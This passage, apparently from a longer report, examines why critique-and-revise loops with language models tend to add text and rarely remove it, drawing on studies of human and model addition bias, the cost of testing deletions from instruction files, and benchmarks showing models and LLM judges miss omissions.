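# The add-only ratchet in critique-and-revise loops for model-written text

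## What a critique-and-revise loop is and what counts as bloat

A critique-and-revise loop uses language models to improve a text. A model comments on the text, the same model or another revises it in light of the comments, and the process repeats. People run these loops on abstracts, chat replies, computer code, prompts for other models, and the files of standing instructions that coding agents read before they start work.

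The add-only ratchet is the tendency of such a loop to accept additions and rarely reverse them, so the text grows from round to round. Each addition, such as a caveat, an example or a rule against a recent mistake, may look reasonable when it is made. Whether loops behave this way and whether it does harm when they do are separate questions, and both need definitions first.

### One round of the loop

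Each round starts from a draft and involves up to three roles. A critic lists the draft's faults, a reviser uses the draft and the list to write a new version, and a judge decides whether the new version replaces the old one. The next round starts from the version that was kept, and the process repeats until a stopping rule ends it. One model may play all three roles. Often there is no judge, and every revision is kept.

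Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its best-known early form. They used one model, $M$, for everything. Write $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the draft after $t$ rounds, and $p$ for the written instructions that go with each step; the double bar means joining texts end to end. The first draft is $y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \| x)$. Each round then has two steps:

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \| x \| y_t)$$

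$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$$

The model reads the task and the current draft and writes feedback, $fb_t$. It then rereads the task, along with all the drafts and feedback so far, and writes the next draft. Including the history is meant to keep it from repeating old mistakes. Worked examples in the feedback prompt steer the model towards comments that identify a particular phrase and propose a concrete change. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the main experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal.

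Those two lines don't compare $y_{t+1}$ with $y_t$. The loop outputs the last draft by default, so there is no judge to choose between drafts. Madaan and colleagues made exceptions for two of their seven tasks, inventing acronyms and replying in a conversation. For these, the critic also scored each draft, and they kept the one with the highest total. For conversation, however, they excluded the first draft, so the loop could not select the original as the best.

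Across the paper's tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the models, looping beat a single attempt by about 20 percentage points on average, though it did almost nothing for arithmetic word problems. These results were based on preferences and task scores, not length. The paper describes the refined conversational replies as "generally more elaborate" than the first attempts, which is unsurprising because the critic marked each reply on ten qualities, including how informative, engaging and specific it was, but not on brevity. Revision could also shorten code. When the critic objected that a program added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the reviser used the formula N(N+1)/2 instead, which made the program shorter and faster.

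So the procedure has no built-in tendency to add or cut, and much depends on what the critic looks for. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures on code and arithmetic by hand, and attributed 94 percent to faulty feedback and 6 percent to faulty rewriting. On those tasks, at least, the reviser mostly did what the critic asked, even when the feedback was wrong.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a critique-and-revise loop to make training data. They provoked a model into a harmful reply, had it criticise the reply against a written principle, and then had it rewrite the reply to remove the harmful content. They collected four revisions for each provocation, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and trained a new model on the revisions from every round. They did not test whether each revision was better than the last. Harmlessness scores rose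 with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. When they skipped the critique and asked for a revision straight away, their larger models did about as well, so the improvement does not always depend on a separate critique.

Although the request in that loop is to remove content, the revised text can be longer than the original. In the paper's example, a 20-word reply on how to get into a neighbour's wifi becomes a 25-word reply that advises against it and warns of legal trouble. This single example isn't evidence of a trend, but it shows that an instruction to remove content is different from an instruction to shorten the text.

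### Where growth can enter

The loop can make text longer at three points. The critic and reviser may propose more additions than cuts. Additions may get through more easily than cuts, whether or not the loop has a judge. Added text may then stay because no later round checks whether it still serves a purpose.

If the reviser proposes $p$ additions in a round, the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, and $r$ older pieces are removed, the number of pieces in the text changes by $pq - r$. With four proposals, half of them accepted, and one removal, the text gains one piece every round. It stops growing only when removals match accepted additions. The text could therefore keep growing even with a fairly strict judge, if almost nothing is removed.

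Systems differ in which step favors adding text. In ACE, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering*, it is the proposal step. ACE builds up a "playbook" of advice for a model to consult. *PEEK* (2026) reproduces a prompt that instructs ACE's curator, the model that edits the playbook, to identify new insights to add and to "only provide the additions needed". The same prompt also calls for quality over quantity and sets a hard limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Self-Refine favors additions at the acceptance step, since by default it has no judge. A shared file of instructions can grow even if every proposal was sound and every acceptance careful, because a rule stays after the problem it addresses has gone away, until somebody removes it. The following sections cover proposal, acceptance and removal in turn.

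### Length is not bloat

Bloat is text that could be cut without making the whole worse at its purpose. A text can get longer without becoming bloated. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a sentence that included 20 to 30 given concepts, and the coverage score rose from 29.0 to 49.7 over three rounds. If the sentences got longer to fit in more concepts, the added length served the task. Even a short text can contain bloat, as when two lines of a five-line prompt are unnecessary.

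For instructions there is an exact version of the idea, from Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* Take a set of instructions $D$ and a model that works under it. Each task $j$ comes with requirements, and $q_c(D, j)$ is the probability that the model's response to $j$ meets requirement $c$. Some sets of instructions achieve the highest average probability that any set can. Let $\mathcal{M}$ stand for the collection of those sets. The minimum cover is its smallest member:

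$$D_\star = \underset{D \in \mathcal{M}}{\operatorname{argmin}} |D|, \qquad \mathcal{M} = \underset{D}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \mathrm{E}[q_c(D, j)]$$

Performance comes first here and size only breaks ties, so a shorter prompt that does the job slightly worse is not a minimum cover. The excess size of a prompt is the number of its instructions divided by the number in the minimum cover, minus one:

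$$\text{excess size} = \frac{|D|}{|D_\star|} - 1$$

Suppose a prompt for writing summaries has five rules:

1. Use at most three sentences.
2. Avoid jargon.
3. Name the source.
4. Keep the summary to three sentences or fewer.
5. Write in plain words, without technical terms.

The sentence limit appears twice, and so does the ban on jargon. Three rules would do the same work, so the excess size is 5/3 − 1, or 67 percent. (The duplicates make up only 40 percent of the prompt. Excess size comes out higher because it divides by what the task needs and not by what is there.)

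This assumes that stating a rule twice gains nothing, which is one of Chakrabarti's premises and may not always hold. If repetition did make the model comply more often, the definition would still apply, because the five-rule prompt would outperform every three-rule one and the duplicates would no longer be excess. Another premise is that each added rule lowers compliance with some of the others. Without it, surplus rules would clutter the prompt but do little harm.

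In practice nobody can compute the minimum cover of a long prompt, because the number of subsets to test doubles with every instruction. Chakrabarti instead uses a reference set, the original instructions from IFEval, which is a benchmark of requests whose requirements a program can check. Even that set was slightly too big. Of 300 reference instructions, 17.3 percent were unnecessary because the model did the same thing without them. Removing them shrank the average set from 2.2 instructions to 1.8 and barely changed compliance, which went from 85.6 percent to 85.4. Measuring excess size against the reference set therefore understates the true excess, and figures with different baselines cannot be compared directly.

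Excess size counts instructions, not words, so it doesn't change when a rule grows from one line to six. Used alone, it also favors unlimited deletion, since an empty prompt scores minus 100 percent. Chakrabarti therefore reports it alongside the share of requirements met, and a cut counts as an improvement only if that share does not fall.

### Prose, prompts and instruction files

These definitions fit some kinds of text better than others, and the available evidence differs too. Bloat in prose is partly a matter of judgement, because prose has no list of requirements that a program can check. Researchers can count the words after each round and ask people or a model which version is better. But a preference for the longer version does not show that every added sentence was useful, and two readers may want different things from the same essay.

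Prompts for a task with a score are easier to study. You can delete a rule and see whether the score drops, which is the leave-one-out test that Chakrabarti ran on the IFEval instructions. Criticism in such loops usually starts from results. In the general pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model reads the current prompt and records of what happened when another model used it, then writes feedback on how to revise the prompt. The weakness of relying on a score is that it covers only the examples in the test, so a rule for a rare case will look like bloat until that case turns up.

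Software projects also keep instruction files for their coding agents, with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that persist for months. Both people and agents edit these files, often with no score to measure whether an edit helped. Researchers can read a file's history edit by edit, and Chakrabarti used such histories to follow 247,694 individual instructions through 1,867 public repositories. The histories provide a lot of data about growth, but they seldom show whether a model's critique prompted a given edit. They are therefore better evidence on whether rules are ever removed than on what model critics propose.

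### The claim and its rivals

This report tests whether critique-and-revise loops add text and seldom remove it, and whether much of the resulting growth is bloat. Chakrabarti makes both claims about instruction files, in which the number of instructions rose by an average of 226 percent over the files' lifetimes. That figure supports only the first claim, because a file might triple in length when its project has three times as much to explain. Telling bloat from necessary growth requires testing performance with the extra rules removed.

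There are two objections to the view that critique-and-revise loops bloat text. The first is that the added length is useful. Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed contexts, and they report a case in which a single rewrite cut an agent's accumulated notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 and accuracy fell from 66.7 percent to 57.1 percent. The second is that revision doesn't necessarily make text keep growing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each, under a prompt that forbade new information, and found that every abstract settled down. The first loop was designed to accumulate material and the second was restricted from adding it, so a single answer about bloat is unlikely to cover both.

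## Why revisers and critics propose additions

ACE's curator is prompted only to add, which explains why its playbook grows. In most loops, someone asks a model to improve a draft or say what is wrong with it, and the model is free to suggest cuts. If it still proposes mostly additions, something other than the request must explain why. Psychologists looked for this tendency in people before anyone looked for it in models, and the tests on models use tasks from that research.

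### People and the option of removing

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people change things. In one, participants got a Lego structure whose roof, held up by a single block at one corner, covered a small figurine. They had to strengthen it to carry a masonry brick. As Converse explains in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, they could earn a dollar, minus ten cents for each Lego brick they added. Most people's first thought was to put three more bricks under the roof. Removing the existing block would have cost nothing and let the roof rest on the base, with enough room for the figurine.

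Of 98 participants who heard only the price of adding, 40 removed the block, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. The researchers told another 99 that removing pieces was free, and 60 of those removed it. Removal had been free for both groups, so the reminder changed nobody's incentives. The rise from 41 to 61 percent suggests that some people would have taken the cheaper route but hadn't thought of it. Adams told the University of Virginia that this was the point of the comparison, since people might also think of removing a piece and still judge it safer to add. Some perhaps did, because 39 of the 99 didn't remove the block even after the reminder. (The reminder may also have reassured people that they were allowed to take the structure apart, which is not quite the same as bringing the idea to mind.)

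Adams and colleagues also found that people missed a useful removal more often when they had only one try at a problem or were under a heavier mental load. They conclude that people search for additions by default and so overlook removals.

Later studies support the finding, with limits. Fillon and colleagues repeated part of the work in 2022 and collected 1,155 ideas for adding and 297 for removing. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists this as a success. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, got a weaker result from 55 adults in Sweden and the United States. In their Lego task, a preference for adding appeared only when they counted answers that both added and removed bricks as additive. Swedish adults removed more than Americans did, and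 children aged nine and ten added more than adults when asked to make patterns symmetrical.

Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, had criticised the original experiments, partly because the instructions mentioned adding before removing. Juvrud and colleagues varied that order in the Lego task and found that it made no difference. But practice did make a difference in a computer game they built for the study, where players who had learned to open doors by removing blocks from a platform tended to keep removing them. The human bias toward adding seems to be real but moderate, and fairly easy to shift.

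### The first tests on language models

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave tasks of this kind to six models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families, though not every model got every task. The models answered each request with no memory of earlier answers. The standing instructions told the model to imagine being a regular person answering a question for a scientific study. That is an awkward choice, because a model that follows it well may imitate human habits that it would not otherwise show.

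The most lopsided results came from palindromes. Models were asked to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, so "abba" and "bb" were equally good answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "abba" every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5 percent of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 97.85 percent of its valid answers. Santagata and De Nobili wrote "add or remove" in half the prompts and "remove or add" in the other half, and averaged the results. The models may have favored "abba" partly because it is a familiar string and "bb" is not. When the starting string was "abab", Llama removed a letter in about a third of its valid answers, but the other two models still nearly always added one.

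The Lego version had one tower of five bricks and one of four, and the models had to make them the same height using the fewest pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, added a brick in all 1,000 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one in 76.4 percent of its valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B instead removed one in 98.1 percent. Removing a brick arguably fits the wording better, since it uses no new pieces.

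The models also differed in how they changed a ham and cheese sandwich that contained banana, chocolate or pineapple. Llama 3.1 70B removed the odd ingredient every time and did nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did the same, though with pineapple it also added something in 28 percent of answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo removed the odd ingredient in nearly every answer too, but it also added something new in 45 to 74 percent of answers, depending on the ingredient. A reviser with that habit makes cuts without shortening the text.

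Santagata and De Nobili then asked for any changes that would improve a soup, using a longer recipe each time. The table gives the percentage of answers that only added ingredients, then the percentage that only removed them. The rest did both.

| Ingredients at the start | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |
| 15 | 99.7 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 66.5 / 0.6 |
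| 30 | 76.9 / 12.2 | 93.2 / 0 | 0 / 10.7 |
| 50 | 27.5 / 37.6 | 2.5 / 10.7 | 0 / 28.9 |

The top row is hardly evidence of a fault, because a soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning could probably use something more. Adding to a soup that already has 30 ingredients is harder to defend, yet 93.2 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers proposed only additions. Even at 50 ingredients, the share of answers that included an addition ranged from 62 to 89 percent across models. If the same pattern holds for drafts, models will eventually propose cuts to a crowded text, but they will do so late and usually alongside additions.

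The task closest to a critique-and-revise loop gave the weakest support for an addition bias. The models summarised the opening of Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire, then edited the summary to improve it. GPT-3.5 Turbo lengthened only 1.6 percent of summaries when the prompt called them its own, and 38.4 percent when the prompt attributed them to someone else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lengthened about 40 percent in both cases. Only Mistral 7B lengthened most of them, 59.4 percent when they were described as its own and 75.1 percent when they were attributed to someone else. Two of the three models that revised prose therefore tended to shorten it, so the abstract's claim of a preference for additions "across all tested models" is too strong. The study measured only word count, so it does not show whether the shorter versions were better.

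### Models compared with people

Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave the same problems to people and to models. Their first study compared 588 people with 680 answers from GPT-4, and their second compared 751 people with 1,080 answers from GPT-4o. The tasks were to make a four-by-four grid of marks symmetrical by filling or clearing squares, and to edit a summary of a newspaper article. In the first study, people added in 57.0 percent of answers and GPT-4 in 70.7 percent. In the second, people added in 54.2 percent and GPT-4o in 96.2 percent.

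People also took the number of steps into account. On some of the grids, clearing squares took fewer steps than filling them. In the second study, the share of people who added was 40.3 percent on those grids and 69.1 percent on the others, while GPT-4o stayed at about 96 percent on both. In the first study, GPT-4 added more often when clearing was shorter (69.4 percent of answers) than when the two routes were equally short (54.1 percent).

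The models were bad at these tasks, which makes the figures harder to interpret. In the grid task, GPT-4o's written descriptions were usually wrong, but the grids it drew alongside them were right more often than not. Among correct answers, GPT-4o still added in 95.2 percent and people in 46.7 percent, so confusion about symmetry doesn't explain the gap. The starting patterns might explain some of it. Uhler and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers of filled and empty squares were unequal and that this favours adding. This was another of Fischer and colleagues' objections to the original grids.

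In the summary task, the original had 76 words, and the instructions ruled out a range of lengths around that number so that everyone had to add or cut a substantial amount. Where adding and cutting were equally easy, the forbidden range was 64 to 88 words. GPT-4o made the summary longer in about 99 percent of those answers, but more than 90 percent of its versions fell inside the forbidden range, so most of its additions were a dozen words or fewer. Uhler and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble with the word "not" in the instruction. The result is poor evidence of how the model weighs a large cut against a large addition, but better evidence of a steady drift towards slightly longer text, which is enough to produce a ratchet.

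It isn't clear why GPT-4 and GPT-4o lengthened summaries when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten them. The studies used different models and different starting texts. Santagata and De Nobili had each model edit a summary it had written from a long passage, whereas Uhler and colleagues supplied a short summary that may have left more out. The soup results suggest that the fullness of the starting text matters a good deal.

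Neither study included a model released after 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Wu and colleagues used a newer model, but their ban on new information left it little opportunity to add.

### What model critics ask for

All these experiments tested revisers, but a critic's feedback determines what the reviser works on. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from eight models on about 1,300 very short stories. The researchers left a quarter of the stories intact and damaged the rest by translating them into German and back ten times, swapping two sentences, or deleting one. They also had 64 annotators write their own feedback before reading a model's. Gemini 1.5 Flash then sorted the comments from both groups by type, and its labels agreed with a human's on 84 percent of a sample of 480.

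People were more likely than models to report no problem, and they commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence. Models commented more on style and on "adding or removing information". The sorting scheme had separate labels for additions and removals, and according to an appendix, models were more likely than people to call for a removal. This doesn't show whether models ask for more additions than removals, but it is evidence against the idea that a model critic can only ask for additions.

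Most of the models stood out for how seldom they left a story alone. Every prompt told the model to declare the text perfect if it had no problems. The Gemma and Gemini models did so in 3 to 7 percent of cases, GPT-4 in 25 percent and GPT-3.5 in 43 percent. One piece of feedback in the paper, on a four-sentence story about a girl whose brother jumps out at her, shows what can happen when a critic has to say something. The critic asked for a fuller description of the leap, more varied sentences, a reason for the girl's hesitation and more about how she felt afterwards, but suggested no cuts. Following all of this advice would make the story much longer.

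The models were also poor at detecting when something was missing. They labeled a story perfect 21 percent of the time when Rashkin and colleagues had deleted a sentence from it, and 23 percent of the time when it was intact. On a scale from 0 to 1, annotators scored the feedback 0.37 for addressing a deleted sentence and 0.58 for addressing damage from translation. A critic's request for more detail is therefore weak evidence that the text is missing something.

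The models in this study gave worse advice when a story had less to fix. Their suggestions scored 0.63 for correctness on intact stories and 0.77 on stories damaged by translation. Each round of a loop should leave fewer faults, so a critic that keeps commenting at the same rate will probably give worse advice as the draft improves. This is an extrapolation, because the models commented on each story only once.

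### Training text and training on preferences

The text that models learn from may be one cause. Winter and colleagues found that words such as "add" and "more" are more common in a large collection of American English than "subtract" and "less". They also found that GPT-3 was more likely to write "adding" than "removing" after a verb of change, and that the gap was wider after a verb of improvement. Uhler and colleagues, who describe this work, think their own models reproduced these associations and sometimes exaggerated them.

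Models may also propose additions for a simpler reason, which is that most published text is finished and doesn't show what the writer deleted. A model trained on it would see far more examples of good sentences than of good deletions. This is speculation, and none of these studies tests it.

The explanation from training text does not easily account for the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B added to a five-ingredient soup in 99.9 percent of answers but removed a brick from a tower in 98.1 percent. The details of the task could override any general association it had between improving and adding. A proper test would retrain a model on text with the imbalance removed, which Uhler and colleagues suggest as future work.

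Another possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model according to judgements about which of its answers are better. If the judges prefer longer answers, as later evidence suggests they often do, the model will learn to write them, and the habit could carry over into revision. This might help explain why models that all learned from large amounts of English differ so much, with GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always shortening its own summaries and Mistral 7B usually lengthening them. But those two models also differ in size and in many other ways. A better test would give one model the same editing task before and after this stage of training. Neither Santagata and De Nobili nor Uhler and colleagues ran this test, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

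### How the request is worded

The remaining possible cause is the request itself. A critic asked what is wrong with a text can point to something surplus, but a critic asked what is missing can only suggest an addition. Scoring criteria can have a similar effect. In Self-Refine's conversation task, no criterion rewarded brevity, so the critic had no reason to ask for a shorter response.

The verb in the instruction can affect how often revisers add text. Uhler and colleagues asked some participants to "improve" the newspaper summary and gave others a neutral verb. In the first study, GPT-4 lengthened 76.5 percent of summaries when told to "edit" and 96.5 percent when told to "improve". The second study used "change" as the neutral verb and repeated the verb more often. People lengthened 48.3 percent of summaries under "change" and 62.7 percent under "improve". GPT-4o, which had little room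 to rise, went from 93.3 to 99.6 percent. In the grid task, the verb made no reliable difference for people or models. Since a loop normally exists to improve a text, its prompts are likely to contain the wording that produced more additions.

Mentioning removal did less for models than the Lego reminder did for people. The palindrome prompts listed both options, in both orders, and the models still nearly always added a letter to "abb". In the first study, the grid instructions mentioned clearing a square before they mentioned filling one, and GPT-4 still added more often than not. People may add partly because they overlook the option to remove, but that explanation is less convincing for a model that has just read the option in its prompt. An explicit instruction to cut is a stronger measure, and a later section covers critics who get one.

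In a test of four prompt wordings by Rashkin and colleagues, presupposing a fault did not produce more criticism on average. One wording told the model that there was one problem in the text and asked whether it could find it. Across all eight models, 20 percent of replies to this prompt called the story perfect, compared with 15 percent when the prompt simply asked for a bulleted list of feedback. The models differed widely. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 called the story perfect in 85 percent of replies to the wording that presupposed a fault and 17 percent of replies to the plain request. For the Gemma and Gemini models, the figure was 1 percent or less under both.

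GPT-4 approved the fewest stories (4 percent) when the prompt asked for one sentence "for improving" the text, addressing its most important problem. That wording also presupposes a fault, so presupposition had no consistent effect. However, all four prompts ended by telling the model what to say if the story had no problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presupposition. A prompt without that instruction might well produce more criticism, but Rashkin and colleagues did not test one.

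Examples had a clearer effect than wording. When the researchers added two sample stories with feedback to the prompt, one of them judged perfect as it stood, the share of stories that models approved doubled from 12 to 24 percent. The share of approved stories that were in fact intact rose only from 28 to 34 percent. Random approval would have given 25 percent.

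## Why a deletion is harder to check than an addition

Even if critics and revisers proposed as many cuts as additions, fewer cuts might survive, because a cut is harder to check. Suppose a model writes summaries that run too long, and someone adds the rule "Use at most three sentences" to its prompt. They can check the addition by running the same task again and counting the sentences. If somebody wants to remove the rule six months later, when nothing is going wrong, they have no failing case to rerun. They would have to show that summaries stay short without the rule on every kind of task, and a single long summary would count against removing it.

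This comparison makes additions look slightly easier to check than they are. A new rule can also do damage on tasks that nobody reran, for instance by making the model drop a detail that a long document needed. Making sure an addition is harmless therefore requires checking just as widely. But an addition also has a quick test, and a loop can stop once the addition passes it, while a deletion has only the slow test.

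### An instruction's contribution

Chakrabarti gives a formal version of the argument. As before, $q_c(D, j)$ is the probability that a response to task $j$ meets requirement $c$ under the instructions $D$. The contribution of one instruction, $d$, is the drop in that probability when it goes:

$$\Delta_c(d \mid D) = \mathrm{E}_j\left[q_c(D, j) - q_c(D \setminus \{d\}, j)\right]$$

Here $D \setminus \{d\}$ is the prompt without $d$, and the average is over the tasks that have requirement $c$. An instruction is excess when its contribution is zero or negative for every requirement. Finding one requirement for which the contribution is positive is enough to show that an instruction matters, but showing that it is excess means checking all of them.

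Ordinary use of a prompt provides little evidence about whether a rule can be deleted, because a good result doesn't show which rule produced it. In Chakrabarti's experiments, the model that maintained the prompt received the results of two randomly drawn checks per round, but no information about which instruction had led to a pass. Its standing prompt included a warning that a round without a failure was not necessarily evidence that a rule had become unnecessary.

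Redundant rules make deletions even harder to check. If two rules both keep summaries short, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a measured contribution of zero, but removing both makes the summaries long again. Chakrabarti concludes that a sound audit has to test subsets of the prompt, not just single rules. A prompt with $n$ instructions has $2^n$ subsets, so the median instruction file in Chakrabarti's data, with 39 instructions, has about 550 billion.

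### How many tests an audit needs

That figure is reasonable for finding the minimum cover, since proving that no smaller set does as well could mean trying every smaller set. In the abstract, Chakrabarti also applies it to deleting a single instruction without risking a regression. This seems too strong, because checking one deletion takes one comparison, between the current prompt and the same prompt without that instruction. Redundancy only misleads someone who tests both duplicates against the full prompt and then deletes both. Deleting one and then testing the other against what remains avoids this mistake.

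An editor can therefore remove one instruction at a time, retest, and restore it if performance falls. One pass over $n$ instructions takes $n$ tests, or 39 for the median file. Another pass may find more to cut, because an instruction may have been useful only to counteract one that has since been removed. The process ends when a pass removes nothing, which means that removing any single remaining instruction lowers performance. Since every earlier pass removed at least one instruction, the total cannot exceed $n(n+1)/2$ tests, or 780 for 39 instructions.

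The result is not always the smallest possible prompt, as a three-rule example shows. Suppose summaries have to be both short and plain, and the prompt contains these rules:

- Length rule: "Use at most three sentences."
- Vocabulary rule: "Avoid technical terms."
- Combined rule: "Write two sentences that a ten-year-old could follow."

Suppose also that the combined rule secures both requirements by itself. There are eight possible prompts:

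| Rules in the prompt | Short? | Plain? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | yes | yes |
| Length and vocabulary | yes | yes |
| Length and combined | yes | yes |
| Vocabulary and combined | yes | yes |
| Combined only | yes | yes |
| Length only | yes | no |
| Vocabulary only | no | yes |
| None | no | no |

Each of the three rules looks useless when it alone is removed from the full prompt. Somebody who deleted all three on that evidence would have no rules left. Testing all eight prompts, one for each subset of the rules, shows that the combined rule is enough by itself.

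Removing one rule at a time takes three tests, and the result depends on the order. If the procedure starts with the length rule, it drops that and the vocabulary rule and keeps the combined rule, which is the minimum cover. If it starts with the combined rule, it drops that and has to keep the other two, for an excess size of 100 percent. Four of the six possible orders reach the minimum. Trying several orders and keeping the shortest result would improve the odds with a few more tests, but wouldn't guarantee the minimum. For someone who only wants to remove unnecessary rules, either result is usually good enough, because both meet the requirements and neither contains a rule that could still be dropped.

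Chakrabarti's data suggest that single removals can work. Chakrabarti found the unnecessary IFEval instructions by dropping one instruction at a time. Dropping a needed one lowered compliance with its requirement by an average of 65.4 percentage points, so needed and unneeded instructions were easy to tell apart. Removing all the unneeded ones together can do harm if some of them are redundant with each other, but here it did almost none. However, those prompts held only about two instructions each, which left little room for overlap. A file that several people have added to for months would be a harder test.

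### What noise adds to the cost

These counts assume that each test gives a clear answer. But a model may follow a rule on one run and ignore it on the next, so each test needs many runs.

Suppose a prompt meets its requirements in 85 percent of runs, and its maintainer wants to rule out a drop of five points before accepting a deletion. Allow a 5 percent chance of accepting a deletion that does cost five points, and ask for an 80 percent chance of accepting one that costs nothing. The usual formula for comparing two proportions then gives the number of runs for each version of the prompt:

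$$m = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 631$$

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 and 80 percent figures. One pass over 39 instructions needs 39 shortened versions plus the original, or about 25,000 runs. If the maintainer will tolerate a drop of only two points, each version needs about 3,940 runs and the pass needs about 158,000. Running every version on the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat. They are far below 550 billion, but still more runs than most people would do to tidy a file.

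A useful addition can take far fewer runs to check. Suppose a new rule raises compliance with its requirement from 20 to 85 percent, which is close to the average effect of a needed instruction in Chakrabarti's test. By the same kind of calculation, detecting that effect takes about five runs per version, though the formula is rough for numbers that small. A harmless deletion has no effect to detect, so checking it means ruling out a small loss, which takes hundreds of runs even if the rule was useless.

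Averages can also hide the loss of a rule for a rare case. If a rule matters in one task out of a hundred, and removing it lowers the score on that task by 65 points, the average falls by only 0.65 points. A test that allows a five-point drop would usually pass that deletion. A deletion that lowers the average by one point would also pass more often than not, and ten of them could lower it by ten points, so the final version needs to be compared with the original as well as with the version just before it.

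Maintainers can protect a rare rule by testing its removal on the tasks it was written for. If the rule is still needed, performance on those tasks should fall sharply enough to show in a handful of runs. But this requires knowing what the rule was for, so Chakrabarti's broader point, that deletion becomes easy when someone has recorded the reason for a rule, holds up better than the exponential count. Without such a record, maintainers may reasonably leave old rules alone, which fits the falling chance of deletion that a later section describes.

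### Whether models notice what is missing

Many loops have no scored test. Instead, a model reads the shortened version and decides whether anything important was removed, so the check depends on how well the model notices missing text.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is a simple test of whether models can identify deletions. The researchers removed about 10 percent of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes. They then gave 14 models both the original and the cut version and asked them to list exactly what was missing. The benchmark has 4,302 such items. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing. A perfect score is 100.

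The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning got 69.6, GPT-4o got 42.0 and Mixtral 8x7B got 14.7. Code changes were hardest, with a top score of 40.0. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and numbers, so they may miss a single bad cut in a long text. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

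Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems and code changes and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9 percent lower on average. Part of that gap may come from the choice of insertions, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in a code change, while a missing line of code leaves nothing odd behind.

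Fu and colleagues suspect that these models miss deletions because their attention mechanism picks out pieces of the input, and a gap is not a piece of the input. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows the model where to look.

A loop that keeps both drafts doesn't need a model to find missing lines, because an ordinary file-comparison program finds every one without error. But the program can't determine whether a fact has disappeared when the reviser has also reworded everything around it, which is closer to how prose is revised.

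Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied missing facts of this sort in medical notes. AI scribes draft these notes from recordings of consultations, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. The flawed note lacked a fact established in the transcript in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

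They tested eight judge designs on nearly all of these pairs. The designs varied in whether the judge checked only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

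Judges in normal use don't have a clean version of the same note for comparison, and they did poorly without one. The designs that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32 percent of notes with nothing wrong. Two of the designs showed the same gap between additions and omissions when Fox and colleagues ran them on a Gemini model, although one of them detected some omissions in single notes on that model with few false alarms.

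The redundancy that complicates an audit of instructions is also common in ordinary prose. While building the benchmark, Fox and colleagues traced 1,791 facts through the clean notes and found that 32 percent appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 passed verification. In many of the failures, some trace of the fact remained.

People may not share this blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task and texts were different, so this is only a hint.

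Poor detection of omissions makes text grow only if whoever runs the loop knows that the judge is unreliable and rejects cuts to be safe. If they trust the judge, the text may lose things it needed, because a judge that can't detect what is missing will approve a harmful cut as easily as a harmless one.

### Wrong items and superfluous items

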